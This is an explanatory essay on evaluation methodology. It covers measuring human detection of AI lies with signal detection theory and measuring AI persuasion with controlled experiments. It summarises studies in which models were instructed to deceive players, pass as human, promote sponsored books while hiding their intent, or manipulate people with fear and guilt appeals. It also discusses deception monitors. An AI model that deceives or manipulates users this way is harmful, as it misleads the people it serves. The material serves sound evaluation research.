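Signal detection theory separates the two things that the share of lies believed mixes together. It assumes that each answer gives the judge an impression of dishonesty, which can be weak or strong. Lies give a stronger impression than truths on average, but the two overlap. The judge has a cut-off and calls anything above it a lie. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average lie and the average truth, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the point halfway between them. If a hit is a lie called a lie and a false alarm is a truth called a lie, then

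d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. For the trusting panel, d′ is −0.52 − (−1.28) = 0.76 and c is 0.90. For the suspicious panel, d′ is 0.25 − (−0.50) = 0.75 and c is 0.12. The panels were about equally good at telling this chatbot's lies from its truths, and differed only in how suspicious they had to be before they said "lie".

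With these formulas, a positive c means that the judge leans towards believing. The sign is worth checking in every paper, because even specialists mix it up. *Deceptively simple* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2013) gives the same formula for c but describes negative values as a bias towards "truth". Its data show the opposite, since the average c was −0.09 and participants called only 46.7% of statements true.

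If a judge catches every lie or never doubts a truth, z is infinite and d′ has no finite value. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds 0.5 each to the number of hits and false alarms, and 1 each to the number of lies and truths. Estimates of d′ are also imprecise in small studies. With 100 independent verdicts on lies and 100 on truths, the trusting panel's d′ of 0.76 would have a standard error of 0.22. Moving the cut-off leaves d′ unchanged only if judges' impressions of lies and truths follow normal curves of equal width. An evaluator can test this by asking judges how confident they are and calculating the hit and false-alarm rates at several levels of confidence.

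### Applying the same measures to the liar

Wright and colleagues also calculated both measures for the person telling the lies. For an AI system, an evaluator takes all the verdicts on that system's outputs and calculates d′ and c from them. The system's d′ is then its detectability, or how easily people tell its lies from its truths. Its c is its credibility, or how readily people believe it whether or not it is lying. (Wright and colleagues reverse the sign here, so that a negative value means a credible speaker.)

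Suppose a single panel judges two chatbots. It labels 30% of A's lies and 10% of A's true statements as lies, compared with 60% and 31% for B. These are the same percentages as before, but now the judges are the same and the systems differ, so the difference in c comes from the systems. A sounds more honest than B whether it is lying or telling the truth. A's lies are no harder to tell from its true statements than B's are. An evaluator who reported only d′ would therefore miss that people believe 70% of A's lies, which matters for assessing the harm A could do.

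If each chatbot had its own panel, the gap in c could instead come from a difference in trust between the panels. The comparison of d′ would still be valid despite that difference, provided that the two panels were equally sensitive. Unlike rating-scale studies, detection studies therefore have a partial remedy for nested designs.

Combining the verdicts of trusting and suspicious judges lowers d′ slightly. If half the judges come from each panel in the first table, they call 45% of lies and 20.5% of truths lies, which gives a d′ of 0.70 instead of 0.75 or 0.76. A system whose judges vary more in trust will look harder to detect. A mixed model avoids this by giving each judge a separate criterion:

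"lie" verdict ~ system × lie + (system + lie | judge) + (1 | output)

The analyst fits the regression with a probit link, which puts the coefficients on the z scale, and codes lies as +½ and truths as −½. For each system, the coefficient for lying is then d′ and the intercept is −c.

### How much judges differ in skill and in trust

Whether we can assume two panels are equally sensitive depends on how much people vary in their ability to detect lies. The psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo examined this variation in *Individual differences in judging deception* (2008), which combined 247 samples of judges. All of the studies it drew on concerned human liars.

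The main difficulty is that researchers could easily mistake lucky judges for gifted lie detectors. If judges guess at random about 16 statements each, their scores will have a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points, and about one judge in 26 will get at least 12 right. Chance differences between judges shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of judgements each judge makes. Bond and DePaulo therefore plotted the spread observed in each sample against 1/√n, fitted a line, and read off the spread at zero, which corresponds to infinitely many judgements per judge.

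| Quantity | How it is measured | Corrected standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge ability | Share of a judge's verdicts that are right | 0.80 |
| Judge credulity | Share of statements that a judge calls true | 5.13 |
| Sender detectability | Share of verdicts on a speaker that are right | 5.49 |
| Sender credibility | Share of verdicts on a speaker that are "truth" | 11.58 |

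Judges differed little in their skill at detecting lies but considerably in how readily they trusted speakers, and speakers differed most in how honest they seemed. Whether a lie succeeds therefore depends much more on the liar's manner and the judge's trust than on the judge's skill.

The straight line probably makes the true differences between judges look too small, because the variances from true differences and from chance add, while their standard deviations do not. If judges' true abilities had a standard deviation of 3.2 points and most judges had made about 16 judgements, a line fitted to their results and extended to zero chance variation would give a standard deviation of about 0.8. Similarly, a true standard deviation of 9 points in credulity would show up as about 5. Judges would still differ far more in credulity than in ability.

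Other evidence in the meta-analysis supports this. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018) explain in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* that judges who did well on lies did not tend to do well on truths, with a correlation of −0.09. The internal consistency of judges' accuracy, which would be near 1 if some people were reliably better than others, was only 0.13, compared with 0.75 for speakers' credibility. Law and colleagues then ran two studies, one in which Australian students judged German speakers they couldn't understand, and one in which Germans did a similar task in their own language. They found no reliable differences in ability in either study.

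Some studies report wide differences between judges. In *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015), 75 people in groups of five took turns giving true or false opinions while the other four judged them. Each person judged 64 statements, so chance alone would give their accuracy a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, but the actual figure was 9.4. However, this is again a nested design in which each group had different speakers, so the judges' scores may partly reflect how easily their speakers' lies could be detected.

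Trust also changes with the situation. Wright and colleagues (2013) describe the usual finding, known as truth bias, in which people call 60–65% of statements true when only half are, so they recognise about 65% of truths but only 40% of lies. The bias was reversed in their own experiment, where 51 people playing a competitive game with £50 prizes recognised 51% of truths and 57% of lies. Their overall accuracy was 54.1%, almost exactly the 54% typical of the field. The game seems to have made people less inclined to call statements true (their criterion) without much changing their ability to tell truths from lies (their sensitivity).

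### Why a system needs many lies

Bond and DePaulo found that speakers differ in detectability, but many experiments use only one or two statements from each speaker. If people see through a speaker's only lie, the experiment can't show whether the speaker is transparent or told that one lie badly. *Is It the Judge, the Sender, or Just the Individual Message?* separated these explanations by collecting several messages from each speaker. It found that the same person told some lies well and others badly. Differences between messages explained 21% of the variance in accuracy, but speakers did not differ in how often people judged them correctly.

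Whether the message was a lie or a truth accounted for 16.8 percentage points of that 21%, leaving about 4 for everything else about a particular message. A bias towards one answer would produce this pattern, since a judge who usually says "truth" gets most truths right and most lies wrong. Differences between judges hardly affected accuracy, but they accounted for 12% of the variance in verdicts and 46% of the variance in confidence. Because confidence depends so much on the judge, an evaluator should compare confidence ratings only within the same person.

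AI evaluations should collect many outputs from each system. Suppose the share of people who catch a system's lie varies from lie to lie with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the evaluator uses five lies, the choice of lies alone gives the system's hit rate a standard error of 6.7 points, however many people take part. With 50 lies, the standard error falls to 2.1 points.

Ideally, the system produces a true and a false answer on every topic, and each judge sees only one of them, because seeing both would expose the lie. If the evaluator counterbalances which judges see which answer, a difference in how judges rate true and false answers can't come from the topics.

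Judges may differ more in their skill at detecting AI lies than at detecting human lies, where they are nearly equal. Bond and DePaulo's judges were mostly watching strangers whose statements they had no way to check, whereas a chemist can catch a chatbot's lies about chemistry by knowing the subject. Perceptual skill may also matter. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, people with exceptional face recognition had an average d′ of 0.02 for telling synthetic faces from real ones, while two groups of ordinary people averaged −0.49 and −0.47. Assigning judges to systems at random, or having the same judges assess every system, is still the safest way to keep such differences from biasing the comparison.

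### Experiments in which the liar is an AI

Few experiments ask people to catch a language model that is lying about facts. One of the clearest is the detective game in *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026). Visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two AI agents, both running on GPT-4.1, about an incident such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. One agent was instructed to tell the truth, and the other was allowed to deceive. Players could ask each agent up to four questions before choosing which one to shut off.

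Players picked the deceptive agent in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. This is a forced choice, since exactly one agent is always deceptive. It removes the criterion in the same way that side-by-side voting removes severity, because a suspicious player has to accuse one agent just as a trusting player does. If players have no preference for either side of the screen, sensitivity is

d′ = √2 × z(share correct) = 1.41 × 0.166 = 0.23

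A forced choice is easier than a verdict on a single speaker because the judge can compare speakers. An unbiased judge with a d′ of 0.23 would get only about 55% right when judging one speaker at a time. The players were therefore about as good at detecting this AI's deception as people usually are at detecting human lies.

The deceptive agent's answers differed noticeably from the truthful agent's. It asked the player a question back three times as often, and 30% of its answers contained a hedge such as "perhaps", compared with 17% of the truthful agent's. A simple statistical classifier using such features identified the deceptive agent 75.6% of the time, and picking the agent that used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time. The classifier had an advantage over the players because it was trained on hundreds of labelled games with the same model and the same three stories, while the players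 had no training. Still, its accuracy shows that a system's deception can leave detectable clues even when human d′ is low. A person's sensitivity depends on which clues they look for, and a panel that knew the deceptive agent asked more questions back might do much better. Players who accused an agent directly were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for the rest.

In the Turing test, the deception is about what the system is. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes experiments, published in 2026, with nearly 500 participants. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a language model at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was human. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published percentages.

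| System | Interrogators who took it for the human | Interrogators who were right | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% | 27% | −0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% | 44% | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.1 405B without a persona | 38% | 62% | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% | 64% | 0.51 |
| ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot | 23% | 77% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 21% | 79% | 1.14 |

The d′ of −0.87 means that interrogators noticed a difference between GPT-4.5 and a person but drew the wrong conclusion from it. If the two had been indistinguishable, d′ would have been zero. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona, an instruction to play a particular kind of human character, doubled its rate of passing as human, so the score reflects both the model and its instructions.

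The score also depends on the human witnesses, whose answers serve as the truthful outputs. Witnesses who gave dull or guarded answers would make the AI look more human by comparison. Students did slightly better as interrogators than people recruited online, perhaps because they could ask fellow students about campus life. If so, their advantage came from being paired with other students rather than from general skill.

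Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite result with GPT-4 in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, where only one participant mistook the model for a person. They set no time limit, and ran a second game in which a man imitated a woman as a benchmark for how often people are fooled. The San Diego team's short time limit may not explain the difference, because the two projects also used different models, instructions and participants, and the San Diego team ran a replication with 15-minute conversations.

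Other experiments ask judges to classify finished texts, and judges can be biased towards answering "human" or "AI". In *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, judges correctly identified Japanese text by Claude 3.5 as AI writing 56.8% of the time, the highest rate for any of the seven models. But they recognised human texts as human only 31.5% of the time, and otherwise answered "AI" or were undecided, so the 56.8% is not good evidence of skill. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, paid people to say whether justifications for moral choices came from a person or from one of two old GPT-3.5 models. Participants were right 64% of the time for one model and 71% for the more advanced one. They also agreed less with justifications they believed came from an AI, whatever the real source, so suspicion about the source can lower other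 ratings.

Separate figures for sensitivity (d′) and criterion are more common in research on synthetic faces and voices. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* reports both for listeners who judged human and computer-generated voices. Their average d′ with generic AI voices was 1.30, so they could tell the difference fairly well. The 37 children in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* had a d′ of −0.08 across faces, texts, art and objects, which is close to chance, and they tended to answer "human".

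In the face experiment with super-recognisers, ordinary participants identified about 30% of the synthetic faces. Their d′ of about −0.5 implies that they called roughly half of the real faces synthetic, so the synthetic faces looked more real to them than the real ones did. The hit rate alone could not have shown this, because a reluctance to call any face fake could also produce a low hit rate.

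Reporting both d′ and c helps only if hits and false alarms are defined to match the question. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, people judged whether faces were real or synthetic after receiving guidance that was sometimes wrong. The paper reports a d′ of 0.90 and a c of −0.28, and interprets the c as a tendency to answer "real". But it defines a hit as a correct answer after correct guidance, and a false alarm as a wrong answer after wrong guidance. Someone who always followed the guidance would have a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the negative c shows that people tended to follow the guidance, whichever answer it favoured.

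### Base rates and warnings

The share of lies in an experiment, called the base rate, strongly affects the percentage of correct verdicts. The table applies the hit and false-alarm rates of the trusting and suspicious panels to different mixtures of lies and truths.

| Share of answers that are lies | Trusting panel correct | Suspicious panel correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 68% |
| 50% | 60% | 64.5% |
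| 90% | 36% | 61% |

Which panel is more accurate depends on the mix of true and false statements, although neither panel's sensitivity changes. A report that people detect a chatbot's lies with 84% accuracy therefore means little without the base rate. In this case, 90% of the statements are true, so people would be more accurate if they believed everything.

Experimenters usually make half of the statements lies, which gives the most information about d′ for a given number of judgements. Real users probably meet far fewer deliberate lies, so an answer they suspect is less likely to be a lie. If 10% of answers are lies, only 18% of the answers that the suspicious panel flags are lies, compared with 66% when half of the answers are lies.

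The share of answers that are lies also affects how suspicious a judge should be. A judge with a d′ of 0.75 who knows that 10% of answers are lies, and wants to be right as often as possible, should call an answer a lie only on very strong evidence, and would catch fewer than 1% of the lies. Truth bias can therefore be reasonable when most answers are honest, but not when believing a lie does much more harm than doubting a truth.

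A judge's criterion in an experiment is a poor guide to the same person's criterion in everyday use, partly because asking "Is this a lie?" warns the judge that it might be. RogueAI's players knew that one agent might deceive them, and the San Diego interrogators knew that one witness was an AI. To find out how often unsuspecting users catch a lie, an evaluator can let them use the system for an ordinary task, record how often they act on its false and true claims, and explain the deception afterwards. Wright and colleagues did not draw attention to the even split between lies and truths in their game, so that players could not plan their answers around it.

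Evaluators often test warnings and other protections by counting how many lies people catch with and without them. The experiment also needs to include true answers, to show whether a protection helps people tell lies from true answers or only makes them more suspicious. Suppose a warning turns the trusting panel into the suspicious one. The share of lies caught doubles from 30% to 60%, but the share of true answers rejected also rises from 10% to 31%, and d′ doesn't improve. A warning that raised the hit rate to 60% and left false alarms at 10% would double d′ to 1.53.

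In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when it was wrong, and that tools for checking its claims made them more sceptical. Greater scepticism is an improvement if people direct it at the false claims, but if they become equally sceptical of the true ones, the tool has only changed their criterion. Advice to look for logically invalid statements might improve their sensitivity, since an MIT Media Lab experiment on deceptive AI explanations suggests that noticing such statements helps people tell whether a system is right. The same experiment found that some people who were confident in their own knowledge were more influenced by misleading reasoning, so evaluators shouldn't select judges by their confidence.

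### Deciding what counts as an AI lie

To calculate a hit rate, an evaluator has to know which outputs are lies. For people, the usual definition of a lie requires a deliberate attempt to make someone believe what the speaker thinks is untrue. Experimenters can produce such lies by asking participants for their opinions, then telling them to argue the opposite. It is much harder to establish what a language model believes or intends, so researchers have used several substitutes.

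*Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts false, inaccurate or misleading information from a chatbot as deception, whatever caused it. This definition is easy to apply and suits a study of how users are misled. But under it, a judge who spots a wrong date has detected deception, even if the system made a mistake.

*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception more narrowly, still without referring to intentions. An output is deceptive if it contradicts information the system has from its training or the conversation, and if a reader who trusted it and acted on it would help the system carry out its instructions. A chatbot meets both conditions if its instructions contain the true sales figure and it quotes a higher one to close a deal, but not if it guesses too high without access to the figure.

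Studies that use games usually label speakers as deceptive instead of labeling each statement. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) had language models play Mafia, a party game in which a few secret killers hide among the other players, and counted everything the killers said as a lie. The judge was another language model, which tried to identify the killers from the transcript. RogueAI also labels by role, although its deceptive agent could tell the truth whenever that seemed more convincing.

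Labelling statements by the speaker's role, deceptive or honest, can greatly understate how well people detect lies. Suppose that judges call 60% of false statements and 30% of true ones lies, which is a d′ of 0.78. If a deceptive agent lies in only 40% of its statements, judges will flag 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42% of its statements, compared with 30% for an honest agent, so the d′ calculated from roles is only 0.32. An agent that lied less often would appear to be a better liar, even if people detected each of its lies just as easily. Role labels are suitable for testing whether people can pick out the untrustworthy agent, but testing whether they can detect individual lies requires labelling each statement as true or false.

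Some researchers have people decide which outputs are deceptive. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compared an automatic deception monitor with the majority verdict of human annotators, excluding responses the annotators had labelled "Unclear", and found good agreement. The paper notes that this agreement doesn't establish accuracy, since there is no independent record of which responses were deceptive. Such labels can't be used to measure people's sensitivity, because they depend on the panel's own criterion for what counts as a lie, and a more suspicious panel would find more deception in the same system.

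An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by eliciting lies under controlled conditions. The system first answers a neutral question several times, which shows whether it reliably gives the correct answer. It then answers the same question under instructions that reward misleading the user. If it was reliably correct before and gives a false answer under these instructions, the evaluator has good evidence that it could have answered correctly. Such lies may differ from those a system tells without such instructions, just as lies people tell on instruction in a laboratory may differ from everyday ones.

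The evaluator should also include honest mistakes, which are wrong answers the system gives when it has no reason to mislead. Suppose judges label as lies 50% of the deliberate lies, 50% of the honest mistakes and 20% of the correct answers. Comparing lies with correct answers gives a d′ of 0.84, but comparing lies with mistakes gives zero. These judges can recognise false statements, probably because they know something about the subject, but they can't tell when the system is deceiving them. On a subject they know nothing about, they might believe every lie. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage for the truth when language models tried to change people's beliefs, so evaluators can't count on false arguments being less convincing.

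## Measuring how persuasive an AI system is

Deception tests measure whether people can tell true statements from false ones, while persuasion tests measure whether a system changes people's minds, with good arguments or bad. Evaluators can ask people to rate how persuasive the system was, but judges often disagree about such ratings, as they did in the debates that Robinson and colleagues studied. Evaluators can also record people's opinions before and after they use the system, and use the judges' own changes of mind as the data. The two methods can give opposite results.

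### Rated persuasiveness and actual change

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people in Britain discuss a topic such as space exploration or higher taxes on the rich with GPT-5 for three to five minutes. They randomly assigned the model to argue for one side. Participants answered four questions about the topic before and after the conversation, and also rated how persuasive the model was. They rated it as more persuasive when it agreed with them, but they moved further towards its position when it disagreed. An evaluator who had only the ratings would have been wrong about when the model changed opinions most.

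*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes a similar gap in experiments with chatbots that asked for charitable donations. Varying the chatbot's personality or emotional language changed how much people trusted it, but had no consistent effect on their donations. Ratings are still the right measure if a company wants to know how users perceive its product.

### Why before-and-after change can mislead

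People's opinions can appear to change even if nobody tries to persuade them, because of regression to the mean. Suppose that true support for a policy averages 50 on a 100-point scale, with a standard deviation of 20, and that every answer also contains random error with a standard deviation of 10. True differences then account for 400/(400 + 100) = 80% of the variance in answers. Among people who first answer 70, true support averages only 66, because some of them answered higher than usual by chance, so their second answers will average 66. The second answers of people who first answer 30 will average 34.

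A chatbot that argued for the policy and had no effect would seem to move opponents 4 points towards its view and supporters 4 points away. Eder and colleagues found a difference in this direction. Regression to the mean could explain part of it, since they had no group that answered twice without a conversation. But regression can't explain the average shift of about 0.2 points on a 5-point scale towards the model's position, because the model's side was chosen at random and regression shifted answers away from that side as often as towards it.

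Demand effects are harder to rule out. Participants may guess that the researchers expect them to be persuaded, and answer accordingly. This shifts their answers towards whichever side the model takes, so randomising the side doesn't remove the effect.

The scale also limits how far people can move. Someone who starts at 90 can go up by only 10 points but down by 90. Eder and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because only 3% of their participants were already at the end of the scale. But people near the end also have little room to move, so a panel that starts close to a chatbot's position will make that chatbot look less persuasive.

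### What a control group removes

Researchers can deal with most of these problems by randomly assigning some people to a control group. On average, the two groups then start with the same opinions, are equally persuadable and regress equally far, so these factors cancel when an analyst subtracts the control group's change from the other group's. The remaining difference depends on what the control group did.

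| The control group | What the difference between the groups measures |
|---|---|
| Answers the questions twice | The whole effect of the conversation, including any wish to please the researchers |
| Talks to the same AI about another subject | The effect of discussing this subject, including any wish to please |
| Reads a fixed text arguing for the same side | The system's advantage over the text |
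| Talks to an older system arguing for the same side | The new system's advantage over the old one |

The last two are reference conditions. They also cancel demand effects, provided that the purpose of the study is equally obvious to both groups.

Even a perfect experiment can't show how much a system persuaded any one person. If Maya's score goes from 40 to 60 after she talks to a chatbot, nobody can observe what it would have been if she had read a leaflet instead. Giving her the leaflet afterwards doesn't help, because she has already changed her mind. Her 20-point change therefore doesn't measure how persuadable she is, and counting the people whose scores changed doesn't show how many the chatbot persuaded.

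An experiment puts limits on the share of people a chatbot persuaded. Suppose 30% of the control group support a policy at the end, compared with 40% of those who talked to the chatbot. The chatbot must have persuaded at least 10% of people to support the policy. It could have persuaded as many as 40%, if it also dissuaded the 30% who would otherwise have supported it.

### Adjusting for starting opinions

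Random groups can still start from slightly different positions by chance. Analysts usually correct for this with a regression:

final opinion = constant + b × starting opinion + effect × system + error

The slope b is the fraction of a difference in starting opinion that normally persists. In the next example, the chatbot group goes from 48 to 56 and the leaflet group from 52 to 56. The last column gives the number of people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point advantage, assuming opinions have a standard deviation of 25 and people's first and second answers correlate at 0.8.

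| Method | Chatbot's estimated advantage | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Compare final opinions | 56 − 56 = 0 | 613 |
| Compare changes | 8 − 4 = 4 | 245 |
| Adjust for starting opinion, b = 0.8 | 0 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 221 |

The adjusted figure is lower than 4 because a chance gap of 4 points at the start would have shrunk to 3.2 by itself. Adjustment is also the most precise of the three methods. If the two answers correlated at only 0.5, comparing changes would be no more precise than comparing final opinions.

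This adjustment can't replace random assignment. Two separate panels might average 60 and 40, with neither average changing. Within each panel b is still 0.8 because of random error in people's answers, so the adjustment removes only 16 of the 20 points between the panels. The remaining 4 points look like an effect of the first panel's system, even though it had no effect.

### Comparing systems from different studies

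A shared reference condition can help an evaluator compare systems that different panels have tested. In one panel, a reference text moves people 8 points and system A moves them 12. In another, the same text moves people 3 points and system B moves them 7. Each system beats the text by 4 points, but A moves people 1.5 times as far as the text does and B moves them about 2.3 times as far.

The right comparison depends on how the panels differ. If people in the first panel move 5 points more than the others whatever they read, B would have moved them 12 points, the same as A. If they move 8/3 times as far in response to any argument, B would have moved them 18.7 points and is much more persuasive than A. The four numbers fit both assumptions equally well.

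An untreated group in each panel would help. Suppose people who only answered the questions twice moved 5 points in the first panel and not at all in the second. After subtracting those shifts, the text moved each panel 3 points and each system moved its panel 7, so A and B are equal by either method. A second reference text would test the assumption more directly. If a stronger text moves the first panel 16 points, it should move the second 11 points if the panels differ by a constant amount, and 6 if they differ by a constant ratio.

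The comparison also needs large samples. With 400 people in every group and individual changes that have a standard deviation of 15, the difference between the two 4-point gains has a margin of error of 2.9 points. A's ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.9, and B's anywhere from 1.4 to 4.0, so the data would not be enough to conclude that B has the higher ratio.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer science and logic questions, then had a language model argue against one of the answers. In two experiments, the model argued against an answer the person was unsure of and won 84% of the time. In a third, it argued against a correct answer the person was very sure of and won 42% of the time.

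People who are unsure of their answer often switch without being persuaded. Jones and colleagues estimate the chance of this as (1 − confidence)/2, so a person with no confidence switches half the time and a fully confident person never does. This baseline was about 40% in the first experiment, where people were unsure, and 3% in the third, where they were confident. The model raised the switching rate above the baseline by about 44 percentage points in the first experiment and 39 in the third, which is nearly the same. As a ratio, however, it doubled the rate in the first and multiplied it by 15 in the third. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the model always argued for a wrong answer in the third.

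### Manipulation in three countries

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion about a public policy, two investment funds or two health supplements. About a third then read information cards that favoured one option. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which was secretly instructed to promote one option and, for half of these people, to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. Everyone then gave their opinion again and had an apparent chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

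The cards were a good choice of reference condition because, like the model, they argued for one side. One outcome was whether people who were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted option moved at least halfway from their first answer to that end of the scale. These percentages come from the published counts:

| Subject | Cards | Model told to manipulate | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 47% | 56% | 1.46 |
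| Finance | 17% | 49% | 4.76 |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 1.04 |

Gemini was by far the most effective in finance as judged by the odds ratio, yet it strengthened fewer opinions there than in health. Its advantage was large in finance because the cards there hardly worked, and it had almost none in health because the cards there worked very well. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that cards presented as reviews from a focus group may have been more appealing than the analysts' views in the finance study. The results show that Gemini beat these particular cards by more in finance, but not that people are easier to manipulate about money than about health.

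The comparison of countries has a similar weakness. Akbulut and colleagues compared India with Britain and with the United States on 12 outcomes, and 22 of the 24 tests showed a significant difference. They conclude that findings about manipulation in one region may not apply in another. But the tests pooled everyone in a country, including people who had only read the cards, so the results can't separate a country's baseline from its response to the model.

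Suppose 20% of British participants donate after reading cards and 30% after talking to the model, while in India the figures are 40% and 50%. If a third of the participants in each country read cards, the pooled donation rates are 27% in Britain and 47% in India. A large study would find a highly significant difference between the countries, although the donation rate was 10 percentage points higher with the model than with the cards in both.

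To test whether the response to the model differs between the countries, an analyst has to estimate its advantage over the cards in each country and compare the two estimates. The comparison again depends on the choice of scale. In the invented example, the model raises the donation rate by the same number of percentage points in both countries, but it multiplies the odds of donating by 1.71 in Britain and by 1.50 in India. Even a real difference in response might not be due to the people, because the policies discussed, the investment funds and the size of the bonus also varied between countries.

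Manipulative tactics did not reliably predict success. In the policy conversations, a language model acting as judge found at least one such tactic in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it only had a side to promote. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed opinions about policy. In the other two subjects, the manipulative version did better on some outcomes. For example, in health it reversed the preferences of 55% of people who had started on the other side, compared with 41% for the other version.

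Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes of opinion, and attacks on an outside group with larger ones. These correlations don't show which tactics work, since a model may appeal to fear because the person is already resisting.

### Models, instructions and choices

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured persuasion by which books people chose. The researchers let 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a book from a real catalogue, and secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Because the marking was random, people would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time without any promotion, whatever their tastes. This gave the researchers a baseline, so they didn't need to measure people's starting opinions.

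| How the system promoted the sponsored books | People who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade and to hide its intent | 40.7% |

The difference between 22.4% and 61.2% reflects both the switch from search to chat and the effect of persuasion. The neutral chatbot is a better baseline for measuring persuasion alone, and compared with it, the effect is 34.4 points. By the reasoning about limits above, persuasion led at least 34% of people to choose a sponsored book. Only 22.3% of the people in that group reported noticing any bias, so asking users whether a chatbot has steered them will miss much of its influence.

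Each chatbot condition used five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the models. This is weak evidence that the models were equally persuasive, because with about 80 people per model in each condition, a comparison of two models would usually miss a difference smaller than about 22 points.

The instructions had a much larger effect than the choice of model. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the same in conversations about policy with American voters. Models instructed to argue for one side moved opinions by more than 10 percentage points compared with the same models without such instructions, which had no detectable effect. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Hackenburg et al. (2025) found in large political experiments that the amount of factual information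 in a model's answers mattered more than the model's scale or tailoring its arguments to the person. Evaluators who report how persuasive a model is should therefore include its instructions with the score.

### Persuasion over repeated rounds

A system's behavior can change how open a judge is to persuasion during a study. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues had people take a ten-question quiz for money while a partner tried to talk them into the right or the wrong answer. The partner was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. A third group took the quiz alone.

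When Claude argued for the correct answer, people gave that answer 88.6% of the time. Most of them would have done so anyway, since people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Compared with the solo group, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one. Human persuaders raised and lowered accuracy by 7.8 points.

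Claude's lead over the human persuaders shrank as the quiz went on. People followed its advice about 13 points more often than a human's on the first question, but the gap fell by about a point with each further question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. A study with a single question would have reported a lead about three times as large as the one on the tenth question. Human persuaders did not become less effective. Claude's decline was significant only when it argued for wrong answers, and people followed it less often after they had held firmly to a correct answer against its advice, apparently because they had learned that it was unreliable.

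Learning of this kind depends on whether people find out the right answers. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, a model that had been right every time persuaded 95% of people, and one that had been wrong every time persuaded 61%. In a later experiment without this feedback, the model with the bad record did at least as well as the other, persuading 48% of people compared with 38%.

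Another reason to give each system its own randomly assigned judges is that someone who has just caught one chatbot misleading them may be more suspicious of the next. A study with several rounds should report the results for each round.

### AI and human persuaders

Many persuasion studies compare AI systems with human persuaders. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 such comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference in persuasiveness (Hedges' g) was a negligible 0.02 standard deviations in the AI's favour.

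This average is not good evidence that AI and people are equally persuasive in any particular setting. The I-squared statistic was 76%, meaning that chance explains only about a quarter of the variation between the estimates. AI probably did better than people in some of the studies and worse in others. The studies also compared AI with different human sources, including paid quiz partners, the writers of real propaganda and a public health authority, so a difference of zero does not represent the same level of persuasiveness in every study.

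The studies also measured different outcomes. Two of the 12 estimates came from ratings of how effective a message seemed, which Eder and colleagues' results show to be a poor substitute for measuring a change of opinion. Hölbling and colleagues explained most of the variation between estimates by considering the AI model, the subject and the style of conversation together, but 12 estimates are very few for a statistical model with that many factors.

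The meta-analysis also covers only models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 got people to accept its answer 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human persuaders. The human persuaders were ordinary participants who often knew little about the questions, and expert debaters might have done better.

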